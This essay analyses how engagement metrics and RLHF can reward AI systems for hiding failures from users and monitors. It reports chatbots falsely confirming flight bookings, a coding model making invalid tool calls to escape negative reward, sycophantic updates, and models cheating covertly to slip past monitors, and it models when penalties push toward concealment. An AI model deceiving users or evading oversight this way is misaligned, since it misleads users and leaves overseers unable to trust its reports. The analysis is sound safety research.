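# Engagement metrics as training signals and the incentive to avoid human scrutiny

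## What does it mean for an engagement metric to reward avoiding scrutiny?

An engagement metric is a count or rate of what people do with an output, such as likes, replies, viewing time, thumbs-up, or return visits. Social media companies use these metrics to rank posts, and chatbot developers use them to train models and choose between versions. The data are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they track revenue. But people can only react to what they notice. If users respond badly on discovering a mistake, or a machine where they expected a person, an output that doesn't prompt the discovery may score better than one that does. The metric then rewards avoiding scrutiny, where scrutiny means any check by a person or by a process acting for people.

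A user asks a flight-booking chatbot for a ticket to New York, and the chatbot sends a request to a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees only the chat window. The user tends to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot reports the error, but gives a thumbs-up and closes the window if it replies "done". Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set up this situation with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the language models they trained on the feedback learned to confirm bookings that did not exist.

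A real user would find out eventually, perhaps at the airport, but by then the thumbs-up would already be in the training data. The rating accurately records how the user felt about the message when they couldn't see the tool's output, but it doesn't show whether a ticket exists.

### From reaction to training signal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and researchers call the rule it uses a policy. To train a policy by reinforcement learning, a developer gives each reply a reward, a number that stands for how good the reply was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days, describes this training loop. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them against its reward signals, and an update then makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less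 likely, regardless of why they got those ratings.

People cannot rate millions of replies, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores instead. Training a policy on people's judgements, directly or through a reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges may be paid annotators or, as in the booking case, the users themselves.

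Social media feeds used engagement long before chatbots did. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users can steer themselves, reports that most platforms train classifiers to estimate how likely a user is to click on a post, watch it or comment, and rank mainly by those estimates. X documents the same design for its For You feed, which scores each post by a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities of each kind of engagement. The model is trained to predict accurately, and the push toward engagement comes when the platform ranks posts by its predictions. Posts that draw reactions then reach more people, whatever caused the reactions, so anyone who depends on reach has a reason to produce more posts like them.

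A chatbot's developer can make the user's reaction part of the reward itself. OpenAI did so in the withdrawn update by adding a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that Cursor retrains on the responses of people using it, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model, trained on data from a pool of 636 million logged engagement events, that predicts how a particular person would react to a particular item. These predictions can serve as the reward in place of reactions from live users.

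An operator can choose between finished versions of a chatbot without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In an A/B test, the operator shows one version to some users and another to the rest, then keeps whichever does better. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such tests to develop its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version in a test typically got 10 per cent of the traffic for a week, and the team compared how regularly people engaged (breadth) and how much they engaged once they had started (depth). Seven of the eight versions tested after launch improved on the one before, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

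Suppose one of two versions of a model happens to gloss over its failures a little more smoothly, and users stay longer as a result, so the operator keeps it. Neither the operator nor the model has made any decision about failures. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that the outer loop of training, retraining and tuning a recommender system might push it toward manipulative strategies even where nobody explicitly uses reinforcement learning.

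These procedures vary greatly in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours high-reward outputs over what the starting policy would have produced. Picking the better of two similar versions once applies little pressure, while a long run of updates against a reward model can apply a lot. High pressure can raise reward-model scores while lowering actual engagement, as happened with Meta's twelfth version. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions, but engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent in the live test. The team now treats 65 per cent as the ceiling for this rate.

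In that episode, the predicted reaction differed from the real one, and an A/B test was enough to expose the problem. The booking case is worse because the real reaction differs from the one an informed user would have had. An A/B test scored on the same thumbs ratings would not reveal the missing ticket, because the users in the test can see no more of the tool's output than anyone else.

Even a sincere thumbs-up reflects several things at once. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give one at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks or good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured flattery. The model also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, since users seldom reward a question. The team judged such predictors too easy to exploit as a direct reward and used them only to help choose training examples.

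### Whose scrutiny?

A user may doubt a chatbot's reply, the platform's moderators or classifiers may remove it, and the developer's evaluators may test it. These checks rely on different information, and their results affect the engagement metric in different ways or not at all.

The user's suspicion affects the metric most directly. A user who suspects that the booking failed can rate the reply down, leave, or not come back, and each of these lowers the metric.

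Platforms enforce their rules largely outside the engagement metric. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, clicking "show less" on a post temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it, whereas reporting the post alerts Meta to a possible breach of its rules. If Meta then removes the post, it gets no more engagement. A metric that counts total views over a month therefore favours posts that stay up, even though it has no term for moderation, while removal hardly affects one that counts clicks in the first hour.

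A developer's evaluators can notice a problem and still have no influence on the decision to release a model. Before OpenAI released its update, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the formal evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the model, and it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns. The model turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

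Cursor ran into something closer to evasion. Its training pipeline originally discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues report that the model came to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them. A programmer watching the screen could presumably see that the task had gone badly, but the pipeline excluded the failure from training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

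The flight booking example is the reverse. The error is recorded in plain text in the developer's logs, and only the user is unaware of it. The false "done" is still rewarded because the user provides the reward. In both cases, the incentive comes from information that doesn't reach the source of the reward, and what others in the company know has no effect until someone uses it in training. Using it also has other effects. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the trained models began talking users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

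A developer can also use a check as a gate. Meta deploys a new version of its character chatbots only after it has passed automated evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Over many versions, a gate is a form of selection too. Models that behave well pass, as do any that behave well only under test, and the developer then uses the engagement metric to choose among the models that passed.

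### What counts as concealment

Concealment is conduct that makes an objectionable act or fact less likely to be noticed while the act or fact remains. It is narrower than leaving something unsaid, which systems do with most things, usually without anyone minding.

A model that books flights might tell the user "done" in three different situations. If the booking tool worked at once, the report is true and the user has nothing to suspect. If the tool failed twice before succeeding, the user has a ticket, but the model has not disclosed the failed attempts. If there is no ticket, the model has concealed the failure. The user gives the same thumbs-up each time, so a drop in complaints after retraining is weak evidence on its own that the model has become better at booking flights. It may only have become better at sounding as though it had booked them.

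A model can conceal something without making a false statement. In the booking experiment, some models asked the user for further details as if they had never tried the tool. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Models can also avoid penalties openly. Cursor's model at one point began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The company had to correct the reward, but the user could see that the model had asked a question and made no edit.

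Carroll and colleagues define a related concept, covertness, as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it and does not accept it. They leave open whether the person must be unaware of how the system decides, of how its developer trained it, or of the fact that a system is operating at all.

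This concept of covertness is both too wide and too narrow for the present question. It is too wide because hardly anyone understands how a recommender system picks posts, so, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, many ordinary systems may already count as covert without having done anything to avoid notice. It is too narrow because it covers only attempts to influence people, which leaves out facts the user would want to know, such as a failed booking. Defining covertness by the person's awareness is still useful here because it makes covertness at least partly observable, though asking people whether a system influenced them may itself prompt them to agree that it did.

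Carroll and colleagues distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, and incentive to whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over some variable. Either can occur without the other. A system may never discover the behaviour that would increase its reward, and a system that acts at random may do something covert and harmful for no reason.

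A metric can favour hiding failures without any intent to hide them. A model that samples many replies to a failed booking will sometimes produce "done" by chance. Users give that reply a thumbs-up, the update makes it more likely, and after enough rounds it becomes the usual answer. Similarly, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques covers systems that materially distort people's behaviour, even if the provider did not intend it, provided that significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

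Carroll and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection to leaving intent out of a definition of manipulation, which is that the definition would then include accidents. This is a real drawback when deciding whether a particular system manipulated a particular person. It matters much less when identifying which behaviors a reward reinforces, because a reward can also reinforce accidental behavior and make it habitual.

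*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this question precise. Let D be the system's decision, U its utility (here, the reward) and X a variable in between. Suppose the system could choose D for its effect on X alone, with every other effect of the decision unchanged. Write U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> for the utility when X takes the value it would have had under decision d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what it observes, the expected value of U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> differs from the expected value of U under every optimal policy. This is possible only where a causal path runs from D through X to U. If X has no bearing on the reward, the system has no incentive to control it, even if it always changes X in the same way.

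In the booking case, X is whether the user notices that there is no ticket. The reply affects what the user notices, which in turn affects the thumbs rating. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a causal diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is. The path alone does not show its direction either, since some users might reward a frank admission. Finding the direction requires holding fixed the failed booking and everything else about the reply that users care about, varying only the likelihood that somebody notices, and checking whether the reward rises as that likelihood falls. Comparing outputs that aroused suspicion with outputs that did not is inadequate, because suspicious outputs are often worse in other respects and would have scored badly anyway.

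## When does an engagement reward pay for concealment?

Take one output, hold everything else about it fixed, and vary only the chance that somebody who sees it becomes suspicious. Call that chance q. Without suspicion the output earns engagement E. With suspicion it earns e, usually a smaller amount, and the suspicion may also lead to a report that costs a penalty L. The expected reward is

(1 − q)E + q(e − L) = E − q(E + L − e).

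Lowering q therefore raises the reward whenever E + L is greater than e, which can be true even without a penalty. If a thumbs-up for the flight-booking chatbot counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, and nobody ever files a report, each suspicion avoided still adds one point to the reward.

L must be in the same unit as the engagement and averaged over all suspicions, most of which probably never become reports. If one in ten users who become suspicious files a report, and each report reduces the system's reward by 200 points, L is 20. A penalty counts as zero if it arrives after the operator has computed the reward or only ever reaches another department.

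### A worked example

Suppose E is 10, e is 4 and L is 20, so that each suspicion lowers the score by 26 points. A misleading post that arouses suspicion 30 per cent of the time scores 10 − 0.3 × 26 = 2.2. A version that misleads just as much but arouses suspicion only 10 per cent of the time scores 7.4. An honest post on the same subject is duller, arouses no suspicion and scores 6. If the operator keeps whichever post scores highest, it keeps the misleading one that arouses less suspicion.

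Without the penalty, the open version would have scored 8.2 and beaten the honest post. Each extra point of penalty takes 0.3 off the open version but only 0.1 off the hidden one. The open version therefore falls below the honest post once L passes about 7.3, while the hidden version stays ahead until L passes 34. Between those values, the penalty removes the incentive to mislead openly but not the incentive to do so covertly.

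The calculation so far assumes that hiding doesn't lower the system's score. The result can change if the hidden version takes more computation or is a little less entertaining. Being honest gives up 4 points of engagement, from 10 to 6. Hiding gives up 2.6 points in remaining risk (10 per cent of 26), plus any points lost through the extra computation or lower entertainment value. Honesty wins if that additional loss is above 1.4 points, though hiding still beats open misconduct until the loss reaches 5.2. Honesty and hiding both reduce the expected penalty for being noticed, so training favours whichever gives up fewer points.

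The penalty is less effective when innocent conduct also arouses suspicion, as it sometimes can. If people wrongly suspect the honest post 5 per cent of the time, with the same consequences, the penalty needed to make honesty the better option rises from 34 to 70. If they suspect it 10 per cent of the time, as often as the hidden misconduct, no penalty is large enough, because every increase reduces the expected reward for both equally.

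An engagement reward can also favor openness. Some posts do better when people suspect them, because accusations and the arguments that follow count as replies. Suppose e is 15, E is still 10, and there is no penalty. The open version now scores 11.5 and the hidden one 10.5, so the metric rewards being noticed. With a penalty of more than 5 points, the hidden version scores higher again. A platform that starts punishing reported posts can therefore create an incentive to hide where its metric had rewarded being noticed.

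The period over which the operator counts engagement also matters. An argument in the comments may increase replies today but reduce visits next month, in which case e is greater than E on a daily count but less than E on a monthly one.

### What a penalty buys

Economists have studied this problem in law enforcement. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) modelled offenders who can spend effort on reducing their chance of being caught and fined, and concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Langlais extended the model and found that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests while more crimes may be committed. On a platform, the equivalent would be user reports falling while misconduct rises. But Langlais also found that the maximum fine is always efficient when offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of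 punishment than to its severity.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning. An agent faces a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution, and earns a reward of 1 for finishing each task. It can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way. It can also report that a task has no solution, but this earns nothing if the developer uses only a penalty. Any cheating reduces the agent's return by k, and concealing it reduces the return by a further c. A monitor catches open cheating with probability d<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with a lower probability d<sub>K</sub>, and the developer withholds the reward when cheating is caught. On average, open cheating then yields 1 − d<sub>O</sub> − k, and concealed cheating yields 1 − d<sub>K</sub> − c − k. Apart from the k and c terms, both expressions match the suspicion formula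 with E = 1 and e = L = 0.

Concealed cheating earns more than open cheating when d<sub>O</sub> − d<sub>K</sub> is greater than c, that is, when the penalty that concealment avoids is larger than the loss it causes. On a task with no legitimate solution, the agent can also give up and earn nothing, but it will prefer this to concealed cheating only if d<sub>K</sub> exceeds 1 − c − k. When c and k are small, the monitor must therefore catch nearly all concealed cheating to make giving up the better option. If both are 0.02, for instance, it must catch more than 96 per cent.

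Adding a fine to the lost reward does not easily solve this problem. With a fine φ, the advantage of concealed over open cheating becomes (1 + φ)(d<sub>O</sub> − d<sub>K</sub>) − c, which increases with the fine. A large enough fine will make concealed cheating worse than giving up, provided the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. In Hochberg's illustrative example, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't work out the necessary fine from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much the monitor misses.

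On tasks the agent can do, honest work earns the reward with no risk of losing it, so a penalty can restore honest effort where little effort is needed. The agent's choice depends on its own estimate of whether the task has a solution. If w is its estimated probability that there is no solution, and h is the effort honest work requires, then honest work yields (1 − w)(1 − h) on average, while the payoff of concealed cheating does not depend on w. The agent switches to concealed cheating once w passes a threshold, which is 0.08 in Hochberg's example. In that example, an agent that is 90 per cent sure it can solve a task would still do better by concealed cheating.

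This suggests that if users can punish a booking chatbot for failures they notice, we should expect trouble on the bookings it can't complete. When the booking tool works, an honest report earns the thumbs-up. When it fails, a false "done" earns more reward than an honest report, which has little to offer the user.

Hochberg's model is simple, and nobody has tested whether its conditions describe the training of language models. Some evidence suggests that a strong penalty can reduce misconduct itself. Hochberg reanalysed coding models from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which rewarded models for passing a visible test and penalized them when a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, flagged deception. Some models passed the visible test far more often than the full set of tests, which suggests that they had written code for the visible test alone. The share of runs in which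 these pass rates differed by more than 30 percentage points fell from 21 of 29 without a penalty to 46 of 86, 31 of 90 and 13 of 90 at penalty strengths of 1, 3 and 10.

The full set of tests does not depend on the probe, so code that merely scored better on the probe can't explain the falling gap. However, a small gap can also mean that the code failed both kinds of test, and these runs don't show what was lost through concealment. They are consistent with the view that a penalty may or may not lead to concealment, and are evidence against the view that it always does.

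### How far training moves a behaviour

The payoffs determine which conduct scores best, but not how much of it a trained model will produce, since a developer rarely pushes a model all the way to the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) addresses this second question. The paper is about sycophancy, in particular agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its first three theorems apply to any trait that can be scored for each output, such as concealing a failed booking.

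They analyse KL-regularized training, a standard form of RLHF. The developer wants a policy π with a high average reward, but does not want it to stray too far from the starting policy π<sub>0</sub>, which already writes fluent and mostly sensible text. So training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy more often produces outputs that were rare under the old one. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. When β is small, the divergence penalty is large relative to the reward, so the policy hardly changes. As β increases, the reward increasingly determines the policy.

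This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each output the probability

π<sub>β</sub>(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the output's reward and Z is the average of exp(βr) under the starting policy, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training takes the outputs that the model already produces and reweights them, with a weight that rises exponentially with reward.

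Now let g be 1 for outputs that have the trait and 0 for the others. The trait's frequency after training is the starting policy's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original frequency gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is computed under the starting policy. It is positive if outputs with the trait have higher exponential weights on average than outputs without it. The trait then becomes more common, whatever the reason for its higher reward.

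Under weak pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r). By the second theorem, if this covariance is positive, the trait grows for every sufficiently small β. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the trait's starting frequency and the reward gap is the average reward of outputs with the trait minus the average reward of outputs without it.

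Suppose a booking model initially conceals its failures in 20 per cent of cases, concealment has a reward gap of 0.12, and β is 5. The frequency of concealment changes by approximately 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, rising from 20 to 29.6 per cent. If every concealing reply earns one fixed reward and every frank reply another, training multiplies the odds of concealment by exp(β × gap) = exp(0.6), or about 1.82. The odds then rise from 0.25 to about 0.46, which gives an exact frequency of 31.3 per cent.

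The approximation becomes useless under strong pressure. At β = 50 it gives a frequency of 116 per cent, while the exact formula gives 99 per cent. Pressure also adds up over repeated training. Three rounds at β = 5 on the same reward, each starting from the model the last round produced, are equivalent to one round at β = 15 and raise the frequency from 20 to about 60 per cent. A developer who retrains often can therefore apply strong pressure in small steps.

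Developers can also skip training and let the reward model choose among finished replies. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N replies from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The third theorem gives the change in frequency as

N × Cov(g, U<sup>N−1</sup>),

where U is a reply's reward quantile, the probability that another draw scores no higher. If concealing replies make up 20 per cent of the total and sit on average at the 60th percentile of reward, picking the better of two raises their share to 24 per cent. As N grows, the power N − 1 pushes nearly all the weight onto the very top of the ranking, and the result depends on how common concealment is there. The proof assumes that the N draws never tie for first place. That is reasonable for a reward model that gives scores to many decimals, and much less so for raw thumbs, where half the replies may share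 the top score.

### Behaviours that are absent, and rewards that are rare

If the starting policy never conceals a failure, p and the covariance are both 0, and concealment stays at zero however large the reward for it would be, because the formula only reweights behaviour that is already present. Similarly, a trait that is always present can't become more common. Modest pressure barely changes the frequency of a very rare trait. With the gap and β of the booking example, a starting frequency of 0.1 per cent rises to less than 0.2 per cent.

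Shapira and colleagues idealise training by assuming that the policy can take any form and that training reaches the exact optimum. An actual model uses the same weights for every reply, so an update that favours one reply also shifts the probabilities of others, including some the model had almost never produced. Hochberg makes the same point against a purely evolutionary reading of training, in which selection can act only on variants that already occur. Gradient updates push behaviour towards higher reward, and can create conduct that the monitor misses as well as spread it. Where concealment starts out rare, Hochberg's model predicts a delay before it overtakes open cheating, and the rarer it was, the longer the delay. This delay alone may make a penalty look successful for a while. In some of Hochberg's simulations, concealment that was very rare at first did not spread before the run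 ended.

Rare high rewards can make a trait's frequency move against the sign of its average reward gap. Because the weights are exponential, a few outputs with exceptional scores can outweigh all the others once β is large. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which outputs with the trait always earn 1, while outputs without it usually earn 0 but occasionally earn some larger amount R.

Suppose the trait is concealment, again starting at 20 per cent, and one frank reply in a hundred earns 3 because the user is so grateful for the warning. Frank replies still earn only 0.03 on average, so the reward gap strongly favours concealment. The frequency of concealment rises to 36 per cent at β = 1, but is only 27 per cent at β = 2 and 6 per cent at β = 3, because the few frank replies that earned 3 come to make up most of the total.

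The example is more worrying with the roles swapped. Suppose frank replies always receive a reward of 1, while 99 per cent of concealing replies receive 0 and 1 per cent receive 3. A trial run at β = 1 would cut concealing replies from 20 to 10 per cent of the total, and the developer might reasonably conclude that the reward discourages concealment. At β = 3, concealing replies would make up half of the total.

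When developers build reward models from human comparisons, one kind of reply can also win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that raters notice nothing in four out of five comparisons, and that concealing replies beat frank ones 70 per cent of the time in those cases but only 3 per cent of the time when raters notice. Concealing replies then win about 57 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of frank replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophantic replies can win nearly every comparison and still have a negative reward gap. Win rates are therefore not a safe guide to which trait weak training will favour, whereas the gap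 in reward-model scores did predict the direction of change in their experiments.

### Putting payoffs and pressure together

We can now apply the drift formula to the misleading posts from the worked example. Suppose a model starts out producing 70 per cent honest posts, 20 per cent openly misleading ones and 10 per cent hidden ones, with expected scores of 6, 2.2 and 7.4 respectively. Moderate pressure (β = 0.5) and strong pressure (β = 2) then produce the following mixtures.

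| | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 75.2% | 29.9% |
| Openly misleading | 20% | 3.2% | under 0.1% |
| Hidden misleading | 10% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| All misleading posts | 30% | 24.8% | 70.1% |
| Posts that arouse suspicion | 7.0% | 3.1% | 7.0% |

Under moderate pressure, suspicion falls by more than half and honest posts become more common. But misleading posts overall fall only from 30 to 25 per cent, and the hidden kind doubles. Under strong pressure, the model misleads in 70 per cent of its posts but arouses exactly as much suspicion as it did at the start, so an operator who watched only the suspicion rate would see no net change.

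The outcome depends on the penalty L being too small. If L rises from 20 to 40, hidden posts score 5.4, below the 6 that honest posts score, and about 96 per cent of posts are honest under strong optimisation pressure. More optimisation amplifies whichever conduct the scoring rule favours, so it does not always increase concealment.

### Does the reward depend on suspicion at all?

Outsiders seldom have the numbers these calculations require. Everitt and colleagues' criterion requires only a diagram of what affects what, which can be checked for a causal path from the system's action through the observer's suspicion to the reward.

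*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision can't make students ill, so there is no incentive to control illness. An earlier definition covered anything an agent would change if it could, so a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

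If a path runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, some choice of numbers will create an incentive to control that variable. In a diagram where the output affects suspicion and suspicion affects reward, by the suspicion formula, the system gains from lowering suspicion if E + L is greater than e, gains from raising it if E + L is smaller, and gains nothing either way if they are equal.

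Each observer needs a separate path in the diagram. An evaluator's suspicion may have no effect on the training reward but still affect which version the company releases. That release decision is a selection step and has its own diagram.

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a recommender system that earns reward from clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the system has an incentive to shape those opinions. In their redesign, the reward is the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but that change no longer affects the reward, so the incentive disappears.

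Replacing live thumbs ratings with a fixed reward model is less reassuring when the concern is suspicion. The current user's suspicion no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive, in this technical sense, to control it. But the reward model was trained on ratings from earlier users, who gave a thumbs-up to "done" because they couldn't see the error. It still scores the false confirmation above the admission, and by the theorems of Shapira and colleagues, training will still make the false confirmation more common. The diagram for the current user is correct, but the problem remains because the earlier users' lack of suspicion shaped the reward model. Anyone applying the test therefore has to trace where the reward model's scores came from.

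The criterion also leaves out side effects. Users may like fluent, confident replies for their own sake, and such replies may also make errors harder to notice. A system rewarded for fluency would then lower users' suspicion even if suspicion had no effect on reward. To cover such cases, a June 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds the impact incentive, which applies to variables that an agent will affect, intentionally or not.

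The causal test reveals little about what a model actually learns. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, see an advantage in being able to analyse incentives without fully understanding a system's internal workings. But the analysis describes optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal. Carey and colleagues accept that such predictions are imperfect and assume an agent "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. If a booking model conceals failures in one case in a thousand and then gets one light round of training, it will still hardly ever conceal them, even though it has the full incentive to do so.

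The test also depends on an accurate diagram, so the people drawing it have to know how the reward is really computed. Presumably nobody at Cursor would have thought to draw an arrow from an invalid tool call to the reward before the company's model began making such calls.

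## What have social-bot competitions shown?

A social bot is a program that runs a social media account. Since 2011, researchers have held several contests in which teams build such bots and score points when other users react to them. The organisers publish the scoring rules, so we can work out how much it hurt a team's score when users became suspicious or the platform removed its bot.

### Points for being accused

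The Web Ecology Project, a group that studied web culture, held its Socialbots contest on Twitter from 23 January to 5 February 2011. Three teams competed for reactions from the same 500 users, who did not know about the contest. According to *When social bots attack*, by Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, the organisers chose users interested in cats, most of whom tweeted more than once a day. The bots ran without human help, though the teams could rewrite the bots' code on the eighth day.

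Two members of the winning team described the rules in a contribution to Hwang, Pearce and Nanis's *Socialbots*. Each team had one lead bot that could score. It earned one point when one of the 500 targets followed it and three when a target mentioned it in a tweet. If Twitter disabled the bot after spam reports, the team lost 15 points, the equivalent of five mentions, but could continue with a new bot.

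| Lead bot | Follows | Mentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| James M. Titus | 107 | 198 | 107 + 3 × 198 = 701 |
| ninjzz | 99 | 28 | 99 + 3 × 28 = 183 |
| Sarah Balham | 119 | 17 | 119 + 3 × 17 = 170 |

The totals add up without any deductions, which suggests that Twitter never disabled a lead bot.

The bot James M. Titus posed as a cat lover from New Zealand. It had 127 points after the first week, against 84 and 12 for its rivals. Its team then made it much more talkative, and it earned another 574 points in the second week. That week, a rival's account, @botcops, warned the target users that James behaved like a bot. Some of them asked James whether this was true. Each question earned the bot three points because it mentioned the bot, while each user who stopped following it lost it one point. The winners report that they gained more points from the questions than they lost from users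 unfollowing the bot.

Suppose the warnings led ten users to ask and ten to unfollow. The bot's score would rise by 20 points. If Twitter then disabled the bot, the team would still be 5 points ahead, but it would have to continue with a new account. Unless the bot is disabled, suspicion raises the score whenever the number of users who ask is more than a third of the number who unfollow. This is the case in which e is greater than E in the suspicion formula.

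However, the winners give no counts, and they changed their own bot when the warnings began. They also attribute @botcops to the third-placed team, while a member of that team attributes it to the second-placed team in *What Losing a Socialbots Competition Taught Me About Humans & Social Networking* (2011). That member is probably right, since Wagner and colleagues found that the third-placed team ran only one account. The member also writes that the warnings slowed the scoring of Sarah Balham, the third-placed bot. Sarah could not hold a conversation, so it may have been less able to earn points from users who doubted it.

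Sarah's team expected users to report the pushier bots as spam, so it gave its bot the believable persona of a young woman living in London to avoid such reports. But most users who disliked a bot ignored it instead of reporting it. Sarah finished with the most followers and the fewest mentions. Sarah would have won if the organisers had counted only follows, but James came out ahead as long as a mention was worth at least a fifteenth of a follow.

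The score rewarded a bot for surviving removal but not for avoiding suspicion, and because users were reluctant to report bots, suspicion rarely put a bot at risk of removal. The winners describe both of their rivals as more realistic and less aggressive than James. A believable bot that talked as much as James might have done better than he did. Sarah posted only 143 tweets in two weeks, whereas James sent a question to one of the targets about every seven minutes, according to *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net* (Staub, 2011). The rules allowed a bot to say that it was a bot, but apparently none of the three teams tried this.

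Tim Hwang, who organised the contest, told Staub that people who opened new Twitter accounts for a similar experiment drew at most 60 responses, compared with nearly 200 for the bot James. He attributed the difference to people having only so many hours in a day.

Some of the bots' audience could not have become suspicious. Sarah's team estimated that at least 60 of the 500 targets were automated. Wagner and colleagues count 202 targets who reacted to a bot at least once, 87 of them as early as the second day. They suspect that some had software that followed other accounts automatically. A follow from such an account earned the same point as one from a person who had read the bot's profile and believed it.

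### How much removal costs

If Twitter never removed a lead bot, the 2011 contest never tested its 15-point penalty. Field experiments from the same period give some idea of how often platforms removed bots.

For *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues ran 120 bot accounts for 30 days. Twitter suspended 38 of them, just under a third. Together the accounts gained 4,601 follows and 1,991 interactions such as replies and reposts. Under the 2011 rules, that engagement would have earned roughly 10,600 points, and the 38 suspensions would have deducted 570, about 5 per cent of the total. With a penalty that small, a team would have little reason to give up much engagement to avoid removal. The larger loss is the engagement that a suspended account can no longer earn, which depends on how early the suspension comes.

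A bot's activity level had the most influence on how many followers it gained. Among bots aimed at randomly chosen users, it explained 62 per cent of the variation. Freitas and colleagues also warn that activity makes detection more likely, so a bot's designer has to balance gaining followers against the risk of detection. They could not determine the best balance from their data because they excluded suspended accounts from the comparison, which makes any trait that leads to suspension look better than it is. Cursor created a similar bias when it discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls.

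Accounts that posted some machine-generated text were suspended more often than those that only reposted other people's tweets. Among the accounts that survived, however, the two groups had similar numbers of followers on average. Twitter's defences seem to have responded to something that users either missed or didn't mind. A metric based on followers would barely have distinguished the two groups, except through the suspensions.

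Yazan Boshmaf and three fellow researchers ran 102 bot accounts on Facebook for eight weeks in 2011. The bots sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 36 per cent of them. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, apparently because users had flagged them as spam. In a pilot with bots that behaved less like ordinary users, it had blocked 14 of the 15 accounts. The pilot was small, but the comparison gives some support to the idea that inconspicuous bots are less likely to be removed.

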